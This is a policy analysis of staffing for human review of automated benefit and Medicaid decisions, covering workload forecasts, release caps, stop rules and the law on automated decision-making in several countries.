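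CMS made a similar calculation for one small part of the work, the short-term exceptions that states may grant for hardship, such as a long hospital stay. CMS's *Medicaid Program; Community Engagement Requirement for Certain Individuals* (2026) starts from 8.8 million hospital stays in the expansion states. It assumes that a quarter involve people subject to the rule and that a quarter of those are long enough to matter, which leaves 550,000. It then estimates that 300,000 of these will lead to a request, without explaining how it got that number. The calculation allows one hour of the patient's time per request. A state worker also has to decide each request, and if that took 30 minutes, the work would require about 107 full-time staff nationally.

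### What the states expect to need

*States Face Another Challenge With Medicaid Work Rules*, from KFF Health News, reported staffing estimates that several states gave in spring 2026. New York expected to need 80 new employees, at a cost of $6.2 million. Maine wanted 90 and Massachusetts 70. Montana had projected needing 59 and had filled 39 of those positions by early March, four months before it planned to start the work rules. Other states reported existing vacancies, including nearly 400 in Pennsylvania's county offices, 94 in Indiana and 40 in Idaho.

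New York has about fourteen times as many residents as Maine but asked for fewer staff. It may have better data matching or more spare staff, or the two states may have counted different jobs. Nobody outside the agencies can tell which explanation is right without the assumptions behind each figure.

The same method gives a rough estimate for a single state. Minnesota Budget Project's *Health coverage at risk for 128,000 Minnesotans* (2026) estimates that 128,000 people will have to report regularly, which means 256,000 checks a year at two per person. If 30% of the checks each take half an hour of a worker's time, the state needs 27 more workers. If 60% take 45 minutes each, it needs 82. Neither figure covers the work of reviewing exemption claims or a margin for busy periods.

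KFF's *An Early Look at State Approaches to Implementing Medicaid Work Requirements* (2026), a survey with Georgetown University, found that 14 states planned to increase eligibility staff capacity. Healthcare Dive reported that nine of them wanted to hire and seven planned to use contractors. It also quoted the head of the state Medicaid directors' association saying that legislatures would probably have to fund new posts first. TechTarget's *How are states preparing for Medicaid work requirements?* reported that another 20 states were undecided. New workers need months of training, so a state that waits for its first backlog before hiring will be short of staff for much of the year.

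A forecast should not deduct savings from automation until the agency has measured them. Some states may be counting on software to close the gap between staff and caseload. Missouri's social services agency has 1,000 fewer front-line workers than about a decade ago and more than twice as many people on Medicaid and SNAP. Its director said the agency had expected system upgrades to make staff more efficient, but many of the gains "did not come to fruition".

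### The missing forecast of hearings

Anyone who loses Medicaid or is denied it can ask for a fair hearing, an appeal to a state hearing officer. The state estimates above count workers and vacancies but not hearings.

Federal projections allow a rough forecast of review work under the Medicaid work requirements. CMS expects its interim final rule to reduce Medicaid enrolment by 2.3 million people in fiscal year 2027 and by more than 3 million in later years, according to Epstein Becker Green's *CMS Issues Interim Final Rule on Medicaid Work Requirements*. Sellers Dorsey's *Summary of Community Engagement Interim Final Rule* reports a CMS estimate consistent with the higher figure, that 15% of the people subject to the rule will lose coverage, either for not complying or for procedural reasons.

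If 2% of 2.3 million people ask for a hearing, as in the Robodebt pilot, states will hold 46,000 hearings. If 7% of 3 million do, as with Michigan's fraud findings, they will hold 210,000. Assuming each case takes three hours for preparation, the hearing and the written decision, the states together would need between 99 and 450 full-time hearing officers. The real number could be higher because net enrolment figures leave out people who lose cover and regain it in the same year. It could be lower if people apply again instead of appealing, but eligibility workers, who are already short of time, would have to process those applications.

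The federal government shares costs in a way that gives states little reason to prepare for hearings. It pays 90% of the cost of building approved eligibility systems, 75% of the cost of running them, including eligibility workers and call centres, and 50% of the cost of processing appeals. A state therefore pays $100,000 towards $1 million of new software, but $500,000 towards $1 million of appeals processing.

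### Budgets that assume people will leave

The Congressional Budget Office, which estimates the cost of federal laws, expects the work rule and the more frequent renewals to cut federal spending by $375 billion over ten years. The Georgetown centre notes that the office did not list the extra administrative costs separately. Earlier schemes suggest that these costs vary widely. Five states that planned work requirements in the late 2010s estimated their administrative costs at $408 million in total, from $6.1 million in New Hampshire to $271.6 million in Kentucky. Georgia, which still runs such a scheme, spent $54 million on administration in the scheme's first four and a half years, two thirds of its total spending on the programme.

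Even if administration cost every state $54 million a year, the total would be less than a tenth of the projected federal savings, so administrative costs are unlikely to determine whether the law saves money overall. They matter more to the states, which have to pay part of them while most of the savings go to the federal government.

California's budget shows how savings from an expected fall in enrolment can offset the cost of checks in a budget. The Legislative Analyst's Office's *County Administration and H.R. 1 Implementation* (2026) examined the governor's January proposal, which gave counties $78.4 million for training, automation and staff time to carry out the stricter SNAP work rules under H.R. 1. The proposal then subtracted $78.6 million because enrolment was expected to fall. The analysts calculated that the staff funding would cover a little over half an hour with each person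 newly subject to the rules, and about the same again with each person about to lose benefits.

The proposal added nothing for Medicaid, although 4.9 million Californians will need a second renewal each year. If half of those extra renewals each took a county worker 30 minutes, the work would require about 875 full-time staff. The administration said it would return to the question in May. Since 2018, the state has set the budget for this county work by carrying forward the previous year's amount without adjusting for workload, and a new method that the legislature asked for in 2013 does not yet exist. The analysts recommended that the legislature set a deadline for the new method if the governor's May proposals did not fix these shortcomings. They also thought some features of other programmes' budgets were worth considering. The SNAP budget, for example, uses a county survey to estimate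 the cost of each activity, projects the workload for each activity separately, and requires a review of the assumptions every three years.

Under a formula like California's, which ties staff funding to enrolment, an agency that loses enrollees because it cannot cope would also lose staff. ABC News' *Medicaid recipients face uncertainty over new work requirements* (2026) reports that the number of people on SNAP nationwide fell by 14% between June 2025 and August 2026, faster than the Congressional Budget Office and others had forecast. In Arizona it fell by about half, and officials there blamed the state's struggles to put the new rules in place.

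Oregon's welfare department asked the legislature for 142 positions to process Medicaid renewals, equal to about 69 full-time workers over the two-year budget, and the state's health authority asked for $9.2 million for a temporary call centre. *HR 1 Implementation Costs* (Jolivette and Stayner, 2026), a review by the legislature's fiscal analysts, found that the two requests seemed to overlap. The health authority replied that it needed the call centre while the department was still hiring. The analysts also noted that the agencies had not described their existing capacity, and that one $42.9 million item was tied to a section of the law that does not exist. They recommended deferring the request. The Robodebt commission wanted this kind of scrutiny, though a delay also leaves less time to recruit and train staff.

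### Six months to measure the rates

In November 2026 the federal government offered states a grace period until 30 June 2027. During that time they must still determine who meets the Medicaid work requirement, but they can test their systems without refusing or ending cover for people who do not, according to Landi (2026) in *Trump administration delays enforcement of Medicaid work requirements for six months*. States have until 11 December to decide, and by late November about a dozen had said they would use the grace period. Iowa declined and planned to start on 1 December.

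The grace period amounts to a full-scale pilot, which few agencies get. A state can use it to measure how many cases it can settle automatically from its records and how long staff need for the rest. MACPAC, a commission that advises Congress on Medicaid, has recommended that CMS publish a plan for monitoring the policy's effects. In *Implementing Community Engagement Requirements in Medicaid* (2026), MACPAC also calls for the evaluation to include administrative spending.

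Contact and hearing rates from these six months will be too low, however, because people who face no loss of cover have less reason to ring or ask for a hearing. Georgia's figures are a poor substitute. The state forecast 25,000 enrolments in the first year but had 7,000 after 18 months, according to KFF, and those 7,000 had proved that they met the requirement when they applied. Most people in other states are already on Medicaid and have never had to prove this. States that use the grace period would get better estimates from Iowa, if it records how many people ask for a hearing after losing cover and how long each case takes.

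## Releasing cases only as fast as they can be reviewed

A forecast of review work can be several times too high or too low, so an agency also needs controls it can adjust once it sees the actual workload. The most direct one is the rate at which it releases cases, because a flag produces no calls, internal reviews or appeals until someone acts on it.

### A weekly cap tied to the backlog

An agency can set the number of cases it releases each week with a simple subtraction:

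release = target workload − other work − (backlog − normal backlog) / weeks allowed to clear it.

The twenty reviewers in the earlier examples can finish 600 cases a week, or 510 at a target utilisation of 85%. Suppose they receive 100 cases a week from other sources and their backlog is 1,600 cases above normal. Clearing the excess in eight weeks takes 200 cases a week, so the agency can release 210 new ones. If the excess reaches 3,280, the agency releases no new cases.

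Released cases also create work later. If calls and internal reviews add 16 minutes to the 80 that a case takes, the cap falls from 210 to 175. The tribunal's capacity may require an even lower limit. If the tribunal can take 50 more appeals a month, the agency can issue 2,500 decisions a month when 2% are appealed, but only about 700 when 7% are.

A cap set at full capacity would keep an existing backlog from growing but never clear it. In 2021 New Zealand's Accident Compensation Corporation (ACC), the public insurer for injuries, told MPs that one of its teams had 41,767 outstanding tasks. According to the NZ Herald, staff could complete 6,000 to 7,000 tasks a day, but about as many arrived. The backlog was six or seven days' work, yet the team could not reduce it. RNZ (2021) reported that this followed a NZ$74 million overhaul of case management meant to improve efficiency.

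The US Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) recommended a cruder cap for Medicaid when states had to recheck the eligibility of everyone they had kept enrolled during the pandemic. It advised states to start renewals for no more than one-ninth of their caseload in any month, according to Georgetown Center for Children and Families' *CMS Releases New Guidance on Unwinding the Medicaid Continuous Coverage Requirement* (2022). Renewals recur annually, so a state that rushed would have faced the same spike every year. States also had to send CMS a baseline report before they began and another by the eighth of each month.

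This cap was the same for well-staffed and badly staffed states and did not change with the backlog. In the 18 states that began in April 2023, 46% of the people due for renewal kept their coverage, 32% lost it and the rest were still waiting, according to the American Hospital Association (2023). These figures don't show how many of the 32% were still eligible, so they are weak evidence about whether pacing protected people.

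CMS later let states delay renewals or spread them out until the end of 2025, but states could only move a person's date later, according to Georgetown Center for Children and Families' *CMS Gives Options to States with Unusual Circumstances to Extend Unwinding Renewals* (2024). Slowing the checks therefore costs public money. If a state spreads its checks over nine months instead of three, the average ineligible person stays covered three months longer.

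CMS also caps the number of records that Medicare's recovery auditors can request from each provider, based on the provider's past errors. The baseline is 0.5% of a provider's claims a year, down from 2%, according to the trade publication McKnight's. CMS adjusts the limit after every three 45-day cycles. A provider with errors in at most 3% of the claims checked gets no requests for the next three cycles, while one with errors in more than 90% can get requests for 5% of its claims.

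In an example from CMS (2022), a provider with no errors in 24 claims gets a 135-day pause. A provider with a true error rate of about 12% could also have 24 clean claims, so some providers will get the pause by luck.

### Growing in stages

A new system can start small and double the number of cases it releases each week whenever it passes a set of tests. The tests might require that no case has waited more than a month, that staff answer nine calls in ten, and that an audited sample shows an acceptable error rate. Each stage has to last long enough for the first appeals to arrive, or the agency may pass only because those appeals haven't come in yet.

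If DHS had started Robodebt at 1,000 letters a week and doubled the number every eight weeks, it would have reached 20,000 a week after about 40 weeks. This would have delayed the savings substantially, but DHS had to pause its actual rollout after about four months and pay for complaints, temporary staff and repairs.

CMS told its auditors to phase in record requests for providers they had not reviewed before, so that those providers could respond with their existing staff. *Recovery Audit Program Improvements* (CMS, 2017) lists this among the changes made after the surge in hospital appeals. The same principle applies to benefit claimants, who have to find old payslips without staff to help them.

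States face a choice of this kind over Medicaid's new six-month renewals. According to HFMA, an association of healthcare finance managers, they can move everyone enrolled on 1 January 2027 to the new cycle at once, which means starting many renewals immediately, or keep each person's existing renewal date and begin the six-month cycle after that. If existing dates are spread evenly, the gradual option means renewing a twelfth of the group each month through June and a sixth each month from July. The permanent workload is the same under both options, but the gradual one gives the state six months to prepare for it.

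### Stop rules fixed in advance

A stop rule states which result will make the agency slow or halt releases. Managers have to agree on it before launch, because once savings depend on the system they will find reasons to continue, as DHS did with Robodebt.

Three measures reveal most of the danger: the age of the oldest case, the share of calls answered and the overturn rate. The age of the oldest case matters because averages hide neglected work. ACC's backlog was about six days' work, but some of its internal tasks were seven months overdue. Unanswered calls give the earliest warning because people call long before they appeal.

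Since May 2015, CMS has required Medicare's recovery auditors to keep their overturn rate below 10% at the first level of appeal, and to be right in at least 95% of the cases that a separate contractor checks. An auditor whose overturn rate is too high has to follow a corrective plan, under which CMS can reduce the number of records it may request or halt certain reviews until it fixes the problem. If an auditor's accuracy is too low, CMS progressively reduces the number of records it may request.

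The published overturn rates look much worse than 10%. For hospital claims, the rate rose from 22% in 2015 to 38% in 2016, according to HFMA's *RAC Recoveries Increase, as Problems Persist* (2018). In 2019 the auditors refused 35,000 claims. Providers appealed almost 20,000 of these and won 56% of the appeals at least in part, according to RACmonitor's *RAC Review Reveals Glaring Shortcomings*, a critical trade commentary on CMS data. About a third of all the refusals were therefore overturned at least in part.

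These figures do not prove that the auditors broke the rule, because when it applies the rule CMS leaves out refusals for missing documents and claims that providers corrected during the appeal, which may be a large share. But outsiders cannot tell from the published rates whether CMS should have halted any reviews, so the rule puts little pressure on CMS to act. An agency that wants people to trust its stop rule should publish the measure exactly as the rule defines it.

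The rule also needs a minimum number of cases. If the true overturn rate is 10% and reviewers decide 20 appeals in a month, there is a 13% chance that they will overturn four or more, which is an apparent rate of at least 20%. An agency that halted each time this happened would often stop for no reason. It could instead slow down after one bad month and halt after two.

### Raising the threshold for a flag

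Most matching systems give each claim a score, and a person reviews the claims that score above a threshold the agency sets. Raising the threshold immediately cuts review work but leaves more wrong payments unexamined.

Suppose a system scores 2,000 claims a day, and twenty reviewers can properly examine 120 of them. A missed overpayment costs the agency £1,000 on average, and wrongly stopping an eligible person's benefit costs £3,000 in hardship and later correction. A proper 80-minute review costs £60 and has a 5% error rate. A 32-minute review costs £24 and has a 20% error rate.

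Singh and colleagues give the expected cost of sending a case to a person as the cost of the review plus the reviewer's error rate times the cost of an error. If p is the chance that the claim is overpaid, this is

review cost + reviewer error rate × (p × £1,000 + (1 − p) × £3,000).

| Score | Claims a day | Overpaid | Cost per claim if left alone | With an 80-minute review | With a 32-minute review |
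|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 or more | 40 | 24 | £600 | £150 | £384 |
| 60–79 | 60 | 18 | £300 | £180 | £504 |
| 40–59 | 200 | 20 | £100 | £200 | £584 |
| Below 40 | 1,700 | 17 | £10 | – | – |

With the threshold at 40, the system sends 300 claims a day to reviewers, two and a half times what they can handle. Raising it to 60 cuts this to 100, but the number of overpaid claims that nobody looks at rises from 17 a day to 37.

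The loss is smaller than it seems, because the reviewers could not have examined all 300 properly. If they took 120 of them at random, they would see about 25 overpaid claims a day, compared with 42 under the higher threshold.

Rushing through all 300 claims would be even worse. For the 60–79 group, a 32-minute review costs more than leaving the claim alone, because rushed reviewers stop payments to too many eligible people. For the 40–59 group, even a proper review costs more than it saves, since nine in ten of those claims are correct. If the average overpayment is above about £2,050, a proper review of that group saves more than it costs, and the agency should hire reviewers for it.

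An agency can also cut review work by letting the software stop payments itself in the clearest cases. By the formula in Singh and colleagues' paper, this is worthwhile only if the chance of an overpayment is above 3,000/(3,000 + 1,000), or 75%, and even the top group here reaches only 60%. These costs are all assumptions, and the £3,000 matters most. Singh and colleagues tested their method on 15 datasets, including some on credit, fraud and industrial failures, but none from a benefits agency.

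An agency can rank its flagged cases each week and release the top ones, up to the cap. MedPAC, the commission that advises Congress on Medicare, describes a similar approach in *Medicare payment operations and their role in identifying improper payments* (2026). When CMS audits Medicare Advantage insurers, it uses a model to predict which members' records will need the largest corrections. For 2019 data, it audits the top tenth of an insurer's members, and for 2020 data, the top quarter.

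A few review places should go to claims picked at random from below the threshold. At five a day, the agency would need 77 working days to collect the 385 files required for an error estimate. Random checks also mean nobody can be sure of avoiding review by keeping a low score.

### Sorting by harm and reversibility

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government about AI agents, divides the work much as Ghanem proposed for security software, with automated rules for low-risk, reversible actions and people for the rest. Medicare's AI approval programme applies part of this idea by excluding emergency care and any service where a significant delay would put patients at substantial risk.

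For cases that do need a person, the agency can set the order of review by dividing the expected harm from a week's delay by the review time. Take a claimant with a 60% chance of being eligible whose £100 a week has stopped. Each week of delay costs her an expected £60, and her review would take 80 minutes, which gives £45 per hour of reviewer time. Another claimant who has lost the same amount has only a 30% chance, but a ten-minute records check will settle the case, which gives £180 per hour. The reviewer should do the records check first. A debt that the agency has agreed not to collect can wait behind both.

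As with AI sorting, a maximum wait has to override the ranking. Money is also a poor measure of some harms, so someone facing eviction next week should go first even if her payment is small.

An agency can also free reviewers by checking fewer cases from those with good records. In a Medicare trial, home health agencies initially have all their claims reviewed, before or after they bill. After six months, those that comply with the rules can switch to spot checks of 5% of claims. Payments fell during the trial, but MedPAC notes that the payment system changed at the same time, so the drop cannot be attributed to the trial.

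### Surge staff and their training

Hiring more reviewers slows an office down at first, because experienced reviewers have to train them. Suppose the office of twenty has a backlog of 3,000 cases and receives 100 new ones a day. It can review 120 a day, so clearing the backlog would take 150 working days. If it hires ten temporary staff who need 60 days of training from two experienced reviewers, output drops to 108 cases a day during the training, and the backlog falls only to 2,520. After that, the thirty reviewers reduce the backlog by 80 cases a day and clear it in another 32 days, or 92 days in total.

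If the agency keeps releasing 300 cases a day during the training, the backlog reaches 14,520 before the recruits start work, and even thirty reviewers cannot keep up with new cases. Surge staff therefore cannot replace a release cap, and the agency has to either hire them before it expands or slow its releases until they are ready.

Simpler work takes less training, as HMRC found with its temporary staff on the Child Benefit enquiries. Borrowing trained people is faster, but it moves the shortage to the work they leave, as it did when Michigan's fraud investigators stopped investigating to process claims. Former reviewers held in reserve would keep their skills current by returning for a week each quarter, and each of those weeks would take about 2% of a reviewer's year.

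### No debt collection during a dispute

A cap makes some people wait longer for a decision, so the agency should make waiting less harmful. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended that Services Australia, which replaced DHS, neither start nor continue recovering a debt while someone is reviewing or disputing it, unless it has express legal authority. People should also have ample opportunity to challenge a debt before the agency refers it for recovery.

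Some people will dispute a correct debt to postpone paying. This usually costs the agency little. If it could otherwise have earned 4% a year on the money, a six-month delay to a £1,000 debt costs it £20. Collecting a wrong debt from someone on a low income can take the money they need for rent. The rule also means that the agency no longer gets money early when a review is slow, so it has less reason to tolerate a long queue.

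CMS put similar pressure on Medicare's auditors through their fees. Since 2016, the auditors have not been paid until the second level of appeal is over. They also earn no fee for a complex review that takes more than 30 days.

### A decision for the claimant when time runs out

Some laws go further and decide the case for the claimant if the agency misses a deadline. According to ACC's *Cover decision timeframes policy*, ACC has 21 days to decide whether to cover an ordinary injury and two months for a complicated one, such as an injury caused by medical treatment. If it lacks information, it can extend these limits to at most four months for ordinary claims and nine for complicated ones. If it misses the deadline, the law treats the claim as approved.

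The rule also covers internal disputes. According to ACC's *Request an independent review*, ACC must agree a hearing date within three months of an application for review, or the review is decided in the claimant's favour and the decision binds ACC. The hearing can take place after the three months. Community Law, a free legal service, adds that claimants don't win this way if they contributed to the delay.

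The deadline does affect how staff work. ACC's *Receive log and allocate review application* tells them to forward an application within 24 hours, and to clear up any doubts about it early to reduce the risk of losing by default.

The time limit has also led to many refusals. If staff are still investigating as the final date approaches, ACC declines the claim, tells the person that the investigation is continuing, and reassesses when new information arrives. ACC (2026) counted 40,694 claims lodged since 2016 that it had declined at some point because the time had expired. The number rose from 1,105 for claims lodged in 2017 to 9,136 for those lodged in 2025.

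That is still less than 0.5% of the roughly 2 million claims ACC receives each year, according to ACC's *Policies regarding multiple injuries on a claim*. ACC says the letter helps clients, some of whom had stopped responding, because it gives them the right to a review. But a person whose investigation is unfinished gets a refusal instead of the approval the deadline was supposed to give her, and if she asks for a review, she adds to the queue. ACC's figures don't include how many claims it approved by default, so we can't tell from them how often the rule worked as intended.

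Germany had a similar experience with public health insurers. Since 2013, a patient's request has counted as approved if the insurer misses a short deadline without giving an adequate reason. According to the Bundestag's *Petition 121155*, the legislature wanted patients to get quick decisions. *Abschlussbericht Studie Leistungsablehnungen durch Krankenkassen*, a study by the research institute IGES, found 12,977 late cases in 2015, but insurers reimbursed the patient in only 86 of them (0.7%). These totals leave out the AOK group of insurers, whose data were faulty.

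Eleven of the 18 insurers that offered an explanation said patients preferred to receive treatment without paying first and claiming the money back. Six said they had approved the request late anyway, so the low figure somewhat overstates the rule's failure. But some insurers, unsure how courts would apply the law, said they increasingly refused doubtful requests and advised patients to object. Of 22 patient organisations, four had seen faster decisions and three had seen more refusals.

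The law has since become less useful to people without savings. The Munich court LSG München held in *Urteil v. 15.06.2021* (2021) that a missed deadline entitles the patient only to reimbursement.

In both countries the agency could avoid the deadline by refusing claims. A better rule would forbid refusing a claim only because time has run out, and would start provisional payments automatically at the deadline. The agency could stop the payments once it had evidence that the person was ineligible. The rule would need an exception for people who have not proved their identity, because criminals could otherwise submit large numbers of false claims and wait for the deadline to pass.

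### Signals that reviewers are overloaded

The rules above depend on the agency noticing when its reviewers are overloaded. Reid and colleagues propose a maximum load per reviewer for each level of risk, and six signals to track. They wrote about people who approve the actions of AI agents, but a benefits office could easily use the same signals.

| Signal | Possible warning in a benefits office |
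|---|---|
| Age of the queue | The oldest cases get older while the average stays the same |
| Approvals per hour | The rate rises without any change in the type of case |
| Time spent on each file | Many files close within a minute or two |
| Escalation rate | Reviewers stop passing hard cases to specialists |
| Override rate | Reviewers almost never disagree with the software |
| Planted errors caught | Reviewers miss more of them in busy weeks |

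Most of these signs have innocent explanations. A low override rate may mean that the software is usually right, and faster approvals may come from better records. The best test is to add files with deliberate mistakes to the queue and count how many the reviewers catch, because the agency knows the correct answers. Reid and colleagues also suggest replaying old cases. The agency first has someone decide them with enough time, then checks what reviewers catch under their normal load.

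At five planted files a week, the office would use about 1% of its capacity and have 100 results after 20 weeks. If reviewers caught the mistakes in 80 of those files, their true detection rate would probably be between 71% and 87%. The files should include cases where the software wrongly flagged someone as well as overpayments it missed, and no planted file should lead to a letter. If reviewers learn to recognise the planted files, the results will overstate their accuracy, so the mistakes have to resemble real ones.

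Reid and colleagues recommend that the system slow down, pause low-priority work or bring in more reviewers when the load exceeds the limit. They also want reviewers to have the authority to stop a process and reverse its actions. Their report is a framework and does not test how well these controls work.

### Overpayments that a cap leaves unexamined

Critics of release caps can argue that any uninvestigated flag may mean public money is going to the wrong person, and Medicare seems to support them. MedPAC reports an estimated $28.8 billion in improper payments in traditional Medicare in fiscal year 2025. Medicare's recovery auditors, whose work CMS had sharply restricted, identified $227.8 million in savings in 2024. That was less than 1% of the 2025 estimate and about 6% of the amount they corrected in 2013.

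But insufficient or missing documents accounted for 68% of the improper payments, and many of those may have been for treatment that patients needed. The improper payment rate also fell, from 12.7% for 2012 to 6.6% for 2025, while the audits shrank. This suggests that cutting back the audits did not cause a surge in improper payments, though it does not show that they were useless, because CMS had introduced other checks in the meantime.

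In other programmes, keeping a cap low for too long can be expensive. Suppose HMRC had kept paying Child Benefit on the 23,794 claims it suspended in 2025 while it checked them at 100 a week, the rate it reached after restarting. The checks would have taken more than four and a half years. If the ineligible families had two children each, HMRC would have paid them about £48 million in that time, most of the £60 million it expected to save.

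At 1,000 cases a week, the checks would have taken 24 weeks and cost about £4.8 million in wrong payments, some of which HMRC could have recovered. Stopping payments first cost taxpayers less, but it withheld about £2.8 million a month from eligible families. Someone who gives equal weight to every pound could still reasonably prefer stopping payments first.

Hiring more reviewers makes that choice easier. At 80 minutes per case, reviewing 1,000 cases a week needs about 36 staff for 24 weeks, and reviewing 2,000 a week needs about 71 staff for 12 weeks. The faster rate takes nearly the same total working time and halves the wrong payments, saving £2.4 million. The main extra cost is training 35 more people, which is about £224,000 at £800 a week each for eight weeks.

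Fraud that spreads quickly needs a different approach, because more false claims arrive with every week of delay. CMS was concerned about rapid growth in new hospices, which care for dying patients, so in September 2024 it expanded its prepayment checks on claims from newly enrolled hospices in six states. By June 2025 it had reviewed 668 hospices and revoked the enrolment of 122. Each review lasts between 30 days and a year, so reviewers can move on to newer hospices.

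## What the law requires of human review

Release caps and staffing targets are usually an agency's own choice, so its managers can drop them when savings fall short. The general laws on automated decisions require a person to be available, and some require that person to be competent, but none requires an agency to have enough reviewers for the number of decisions it issues.

| Rule | Operative words | Position in December 2026 |
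|---|---|---|
| EU General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), Article 22 | "the right to obtain human intervention" | In force |
| EU AI Act, Article 26 | overseers with "the necessary competence, training and authority" | Covers benefits and migration systems from December 2027 |
| UK data protection law, Articles 22A to 22D | safeguards apply if there is "no meaningful human involvement" | In force since February 2026 |
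| Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making | for high-impact systems, "the final decision must be made by a human" | In force for federal departments |
| US memorandum M-25-21 | "timely human review" | Issued April 2025 |
| Australia, Royal Commission recommendation 17.1 | "a clear path for those affected by decisions to seek review" | Accepted in 2023, but not law |

### The European Union

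Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to decisions with legal or similarly serious effects that a computer makes alone. An organisation may still automate such a decision if a contract makes it necessary, the person explicitly consents, or a law authorises it. When it relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the result. Benefits agencies mostly rely on authorising laws, which only have to contain "suitable measures" to protect people. Parliaments could therefore provide anything from a full appeal with a deadline to something much weaker.

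An agency cannot avoid Article 22 by having someone approve the software's decisions without examining them. Under guidance from European data protection regulators, human review must be more than "a token gesture", and the reviewer should have the authority and competence to change the result. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that a credit score was an automated decision if lenders drew strongly on it. By the same reasoning, a fraud flag that caseworkers almost always follow might count as one. To prove that, a claimant would need to know how long reviewers spend on each file and how often they disagree with the software, and agencies rarely publish either figure.

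The GDPR also sets a deadline, which is the closest it comes to a rule on capacity. An organisation has one month to tell a person what it has done about her request, and can take two more months because of the complexity and number of requests. An agency might therefore cite its own overload to claim the longer period, and a hurried confirmation of the original decision would meet either limit.

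The European Commission has proposed loosening Article 22. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that this would move the article away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. A draft from the Council, where member states negotiate, appears to drop the change, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). The present wording still applies because the wider package has not been agreed. Freshfields, a law firm, expects agreement in the first half of 2027.

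The AI Act, the EU's law on AI systems, says more about the reviewers. Article 14 requires the makers of "high-risk" systems, which include many used in benefits and migration, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively, stay alert to their own tendency to trust the software, and override it. An agency using such a system must assign oversight to people with the qualities quoted in the table and give them "the necessary support", according to the European Commission's *Article 26*. That support might include enough time, but the next paragraph, which activeMind.legal's *Article 26* reproduces, preserves the agency's "freedom to organise its own resources", so a claimant would struggle to use the article to demand more staff.

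The EU AI Act sets a minimum number of human reviewers only for remote biometric identification systems, such as facial recognition. At least two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum.

None of these duties applies to benefits offices yet. They were due to apply from August 2026, but according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, an amending law that took effect on 27 July postponed them. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new date as 2 December 2027 for systems in fields such as migration and access to essential services. The amendment did not change the wording on overseers, as the consolidated text in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* shows.

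### Britain, Canada and the United States

The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 in British law. Organisations can now let a computer make significant decisions alone in most circumstances, although tighter limits remain for sensitive data such as health records. They must inform people about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest it. These safeguards do not apply if a person was meaningfully involved in the decision, which gives an agency a reason to describe a brief check as meaningful involvement. The Act lets ministers define meaningful involvement by regulation, and they could specify that a reviewer with too little time to read the file does not count.

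Canada's directive sorts systems into four levels by their impact. Software can decide alone at the two lower levels, but a person must make the final decision at the two higher ones. Departments must also tell people about existing ways to challenge a decision. For someone refused a visa, that usually means going to the Federal Court, and the directive does not increase the court's capacity. So the immigration department could comply fully while its refusals lengthened the court's backlog.

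The American memorandum, issued by the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees federal agencies for the president, covers "high-impact" AI, including systems that affect access to government benefits. Agencies must test these systems, train the staff who oversee them, and give the people affected timely human review and a chance to appeal "when appropriate". An agency that does not follow the minimum practices must stop using the system unless its chief AI officer grants a waiver, which is a stronger penalty than most such rules carry. But the memorandum does not define "timely", and it does not bind the states, which run Medicaid and unemployment insurance, so it would not have applied to Michigan's MiDAS.

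### Australia since the Royal Commission

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended that the government consider a consistent legal framework for automation. It wanted people affected by automated decisions to have a clear path to review, and departments to explain their systems in plain language and open their business rules and algorithms to independent experts. It also recommended a body with the power to monitor and audit automated decisions. None of its 56 recommendations requires departments to have enough reviewers. The closest are calls for more social workers and more face-to-face help for vulnerable people.

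The government accepted both recommendations on automation in November 2023, but the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Government Response* (2023) promised only to "consider" legislation and an audit body. It accepted the call for more social workers "in principle" and pointed to a strategy that Services Australia already had.

A public consultation followed from November 2024 to January 2025 and drew over 40 submissions, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Automated Decision-Making Reform* (2024). In July 2026 the government gave the Attorney-General the task of developing the framework, according to iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*. Under a related change, from 10 December 2026 organisations must explain in their privacy policies how they use personal information in automated decisions that significantly affect people. HopgoodGanim Lawyers'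 *The looming December 2026 privacy changes* notes that this can apply even where a person makes the final decision. The requirement may help people discover that software was involved, but it does not provide for a person to review the decision.

While this work went on, the health department automated decisions about care for older people at home. Since November 2025, human assessors have entered each person's details into the Integrated Assessment Tool, and algorithms have set the person's funding level and priority. Assessors cannot change the result, even if they think it is clinically inappropriate.

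David Batt's *Aged care assessments from humans not AI*, an opposition politician's page that cites evidence to a Senate hearing, gives 989 requests for review in the first five months, against 170 in all of 2024–25. That is about 14 times the 2024–25 monthly rate, though publicity may have prompted some of the requests. According to Aged Care Guide, reviewers upheld 92 decisions and changed 132, while people withdrew 215 requests and another 102 had no legal standing. Reviewers changed 59% of the decisions they judged, but judged only 41% of these 541 requests. If all 541 belong to the 989, about 450 were still pending.

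The Commonwealth Ombudsman's office announced an investigation in April 2026, and the Australian Human Rights Commission supported it in *Commissioners welcome Ombudsman probe of automated aged care assessments* (2026). In October the office found that the department had administered the system unreasonably and had not complied with either of the Royal Commission's recommendations on automation, according to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026). The finding about the national audit body is a criticism of the whole government, because one department could not have set up that body alone. The office did not test whether the algorithm's results were clinically right or estimate how often they were wrong.

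The department defends standardised results as a consistent and fair way to share limited money. Consistency is a real advantage, since two assessors can disagree about the same person, but it does not justify preventing anyone from correcting a plainly wrong result. The government has partly accepted this. In mid-2026 the Senate passed an opposition bill to restore the assessors' override, against Labor's votes, and the minister, Sam Rae, then promised a mechanism of his own, according to *Backtracking Minister promises to act on human oversight of home care algorithm* (Egan, 2026). The government expects a review route for exceptional circumstances to open in January 2027. A Senate committee has since called for immediate legislation to let assessors override the tool, according to *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul* (Yesil, 2026).

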